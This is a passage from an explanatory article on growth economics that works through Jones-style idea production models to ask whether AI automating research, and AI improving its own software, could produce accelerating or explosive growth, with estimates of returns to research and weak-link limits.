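The birth rate also has to stay above the death rate, and it may not in much of the world. From 2015 to 2020, women in high-income countries had about 1.7 children on average, below the roughly 2.1 needed to keep a population stable.

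Jones worked out what happens if the number of researchers shrinks at a constant rate η (eta). If technology starts at A_0 and is growing at the rate g_0, it approaches a ceiling:

A_max = A_0·(1 + (1−φ)·g_0/(λη))^(1/(1−φ))

Suppose technology is improving by 2 percent a year, λ is 1 and the number of researchers starts to fall by 1 percent a year. Technology then never exceeds 4 times its present level if φ is 0.5, or 1.9 times if φ is −2, because the shrinking workforce will only ever do as much work as today's workforce would do in 100 years. There is still a ceiling under Romer's assumption that φ = 1, at 7.4 times the present level.

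In this outcome, which Jones calls the "empty planet", living standards stop rising while the population dwindles towards zero. A rising share of people doing research could delay it but not prevent it. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Jones found that a society that waits too long to adopt the best possible policy can still get stuck on this path.

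## What the model implies when AI does the research

Growth stops in the "empty planet" scenario because only people do research in Jones's model and the population keeps shrinking. If machines can do research too, research effort no longer has to follow population. A company can add computers much faster than a country can raise and train researchers, and it can run many copies of one AI system at once.

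AI already does enough research to matter. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite 2026 surveys in which technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and researchers at the AI company Anthropic put their own gain at about fourfold.

### When machines do part of the research

Suppose research effort, R, comes from capital and people together:

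R = K^b·L_A^(1−b)

K is capital, such as computers and laboratory equipment. The exponent b measures how much of the work machines do, since a 1 percent increase in capital raises research effort, R, by b percent. R replaces L_A in the idea production function, which becomes dA/dt = δ·R^λ·A^φ.

If an economy invests a constant share of its output, capital in the long run grows as fast as output. Output grows at the rate g + n, because output per person grows at g and population at n. Research effort therefore grows at

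b·(g + n) + (1−b)·n = n + b·g

On a balanced growth path, λ times this rate must equal (1−φ)·g, just as λn did when only people did research. Solving for g gives

g = λn/(1−φ−λb)

With b = 0, this is Jones's original formula. A higher b raises growth because better technology increases output, some of the output buys machines for research, and the machines find more ideas. With λ = 1 and population growth of 1 percent, long-run growth is:

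| b | φ = 0.5 | φ = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.33% |
| 0.25 | 4% | 0.36% |
| 0.5 | no finite rate | 0.40% |
| 1 | no finite rate | 0.50% |

When φ and b are both 0.5, the denominator is zero and the growth rate never becomes constant. It rises by about 1 percent a year, as it would in Romer's model with a growing population. If b is any higher, output becomes infinite at a finite date, which economists call a singularity.

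With φ at −2, Jones's estimate for the US economy, growth stays below 1 percent even if machines do all the research. People still have to make the goods, including the machines, so the supply of research capital can't grow much faster than the rest of the economy.

That limit disappears if machines make the goods too. In a 2019 chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones treated AI as the latest stage of an automation process more than 200 years old. They found that growth can explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas, even with φ below 1.

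Suppose output is Y = A·K, with no labour. If the economy reinvests 20 percent of its output and each unit of capital (K) produces half a unit of output a year, capital grows by 10 percent a year, ignoring wear and tear. If technology (A) doubles, capital grows by 20 percent a year. The growth rate depends on the level of technology, so growth keeps accelerating as long as technology keeps improving.

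Technology keeps improving because the machines doing research multiply along with all the others. With φ = −2 and λ = 1, research capital that grows by 10 percent a year eventually improves technology by 3.3 percent a year. That alone would double the economy's growth rate in about 21 years. Each increase in growth makes the next one come sooner, so a low φ only delays the explosion in growth.

Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude in their review of this research, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2025), that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically on its own, but automating research might not.

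### AI that improves its own software

Factories and power stations take years to build, but a company can copy better software onto its existing chips in hours. Much of the recent work is therefore about a narrower loop, in which AI systems improve AI software while the amount of hardware stays fixed.

Let A now stand for software efficiency, so that when A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much AI work. If AI does all the research, research effort is proportional to A. With a fixed quantity of hardware H, the idea production function becomes

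dA/dt = δ·(H·A)^λ·A^φ

and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

g = δ·H^λ·A^(λ+φ−1)

Growth accelerates if λ + φ is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. This condition for acceleration is much easier to meet than Romer's φ = 1. If λ is 1, any φ above 0 is enough, because every improvement in the software also enlarges the research workforce.

The time to a singularity follows from the same equation. Each 1 percent increase in A raises g by (λ+φ−1) percent, so

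dg/dt = (λ+φ−1)·g²

This means that 1/g falls by the constant amount λ+φ−1 every year. It starts at 1/g₀, where g₀ is the initial growth rate, and reaches zero, with infinite growth, after

1/((λ+φ−1)·g₀) years

If software efficiency triples every year, g₀ is about 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3). With λ = 1 and φ = 0.5, the singularity comes after 1.8 years. The growth rate doubles in the first 11 months and doubles again in the next five and a half. If φ is −0.5 instead, the growth rate halves in 1.8 years. Software efficiency must have some limit, so it cannot really become infinite, but the formula shows how quickly growth could speed up before reaching that limit.

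Economy-wide estimates of φ can't show which case applies, because A no longer measures the technology of the whole economy. Because φ varies so much between industries, it must be estimated separately for software.

Researchers usually estimate the ratio λ/(1−φ), called the return to research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and it is above 1 exactly when λ + φ is above 1. On a path of steady growth, it equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, so researchers can estimate it from those two rates alone. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 1, because software efficiency, laboratory staff and computing power for experiments have all roughly tripled each year.

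Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, made the same comparison for several areas of machine learning and computer science. It used the number of human researchers as the measure of effort and found returns of between 1 and 4. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, made a new estimate from the falling cost of running language models and the growth of laboratory staff, and collected others by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, and Ege Erdil and colleagues:

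| Estimate by | Kind of software | Return to research | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only one of the five ranges excludes values below 1. Even the speed of software progress is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates ranging from 1.5-fold a year, for the main stage of training at small scale, to tenfold a year, for all AI software. If research effort triples each year, those figures imply returns of 0.4 to 2.1.

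The historical record also comes from years when hardware was growing fast. If researchers needed the additional chips to test their ideas, software would improve more slowly once the supply of chips stopped growing. Some software improvements help large training runs much more than small ones, so AI researchers with fixed hardware might find better algorithms that they couldn't yet put to much use.

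These calculations all assume that AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues examined whether the loop could sustain itself while people still do much of the work. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. Multiplying software efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to the score. With a return to research of 1, the loop sustains itself if each additional point raises research effort by at least 15 percent.

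Scores rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Even if AI made researchers four times as productive over that period, their productivity rose by only about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining. But 9 percent is an average, and they think the gain from each point has been increasing.

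### Weak links

A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) attributes this to weak links, which are tasks that are all necessary and are poor substitutes for one another. For example, a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert.

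Suppose a firm spends half of each project writing software and the other half testing it with customers. If AI makes the writing instantaneous, the firm can put everyone on testing and finish twice as many projects, but no further improvement in writing will help.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a general formula. If machines become infinitely good at tasks that account for a share z of total costs, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

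(1/(1−z))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one task can stand in for another. If z is 0.5, for example, output doubles when σ is 0.5 but rises by only about 35 percent when σ is 0.3.

Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP, so with σ at 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only about 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti also consider infinite productivity in all the cognitive work that people do, which they take to be a third of GDP. GDP would rise by less than 20 percent if σ is 0.3, by 50 percent if it is 0.5, and to more than three times its original level if it is 0.75. These figures exclude whatever displaced workers could add by moving to the remaining tasks.

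In Jones and Tonetti's full model, a task passes from people to machines when machines become cheaper at it. The two cost the same at the moment of the switch, so the gain comes only afterwards, as machines improve faster than people do. Research uses the same mix of machines and labour as the rest of the economy, so automation also speeds up the discovery of new ideas, which improve machines and lead to more automation.

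To calibrate the model, they asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in several American industries and estimate how far each had been automated since 1920. By this measure, machines did 33 percent of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's did at theirs. But if automation had proceeded at half the pace ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap would be only 0.1 points.

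To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, λ at 1, φ at −2 and population growth at 1 percent. If past patterns continue, growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be if growth stayed constant.

In the other scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points a year. Growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030, approaches 10 percent by 2040 and becomes infinite around 2060. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.2 percent, so the forty years this takes are more informative than the date. If people must always do some essential tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at them, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year.

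Whether growth explodes depends on how strongly it feeds back on itself. Let F be the percentage by which a 1 percent rise in total output eventually raises output per person, through more research and more automation. Then g = F·(g + n), and long-run growth is

g = F·n/(1−F)

If past patterns continue, F is 0.95, which implies long-run growth of 19 percent, though the economy takes a very long time to get near that rate. In the computer scenario, F is 2.06, so growth has no finite long-run rate. A formula like the one for software, 1/((F−1)·g₀), would put the singularity 23 years away, but the simulation takes longer to reach it because machines must first take over the remaining weak links.

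Jones and Tonetti describe these March 2026 figures as preliminary. A July blog post, Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), describes a faster scenario from the same project, "Moore's Law Everywhere", in which growth reaches 13 percent by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent by then, believing that automation will come sooner than Jones allows.

Some evidence supports this objection. In Jones and Tonetti's computer scenario, the share of tasks left to people initially shrinks by about 4 percent a year. Tadepalli estimates a much faster rate for AI research, based on tests by the nonprofit METR. The tests measure the length of the tasks that AI can complete with a 50 percent chance of success, where length is the time a skilled person needs. That length has doubled about every four months since 2023, and Tadepalli estimates that each doubling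 automates about 60 percent of the research work that only people could do before.

However, METR's tests mostly involve software, while Jones and Tonetti's weak links include rewiring an old building and looking after a confused patient at night. AI research could therefore be almost fully automated long before the economy as a whole. The question is then how much explosive growth in one sector would help the others.

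In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which discoveries in one sector help research in others. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in either software or hardware technology raises the rate of discovery by 0.7 percent in its own sector and by 0.4 percent in the other. Neither sector could sustain accelerating growth alone, because 0.7 is below 1. But when both technologies improve by 1 percent, the rate of discovery in each sector rises by 1.1 percent, which is above 1, so growth accelerates.

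With more sectors, these percentages form a matrix. The matrix's largest eigenvalue measures the combined strength of all the loops, and growth explodes if it is above 1. In the example it is 1.1. The loops can also run through money, since better AI increases output and some of that output pays for more chips and research.

In a simulation based on recent AI progress, Davidson and colleagues found that fully automating software research and automating just 5 percent of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Weak links don't change this result if automation advances fast enough. Much of the difference between six years and Jones and Tonetti's forty arises because Davidson and colleagues start with software research already fully automated, whereas Jones and Tonetti's economy automates its tasks one after another at a pace based on the past.

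### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

The calculation for software treated research effort as a single quantity, so doubling the number of AI researchers had the same effect as making each one twice as productive. Tadepalli objects that, on this reasoning, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Likewise, many cheap AI systems may be unable to do what a single, more capable system can.

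Tadepalli separates efficiency, the research output that a unit of computing provides on tasks AI can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do. With fixed hardware and a fixed number of human researchers, progress accelerates only if both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. Improving capability alone spreads the same chips over more tasks without increasing the total supply of AI labour.

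Each condition has its own return to research, which must be above 1:

- **Efficiency:** the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort.
- **Capability:** the rate at which the share of tasks left to people shrinks, divided by (1−σ) times the growth rate of research effort.

Tadepalli puts the return for efficiency at 1.07 and the return for capability at 3.45, with σ at 0.61. Improving efficiency is therefore more likely to be the bottleneck, although most of the excitement is about capability. A 6 percent reduction in the efficiency return would be enough to rule out an explosion.

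Both estimates are very uncertain. Both conditions held in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, and efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, since the data are noisy and cover different periods. Knowing how fast AI is getting cheaper to run would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

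The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, and a shortage of it could prevent an explosion even if both conditions held. The model also treats an AI with better research judgement than any person as merely more efficient, and it always leaves some tasks to people. It therefore can't show what would happen if AI took over research completely, which is the case Eth and Davidson started from.
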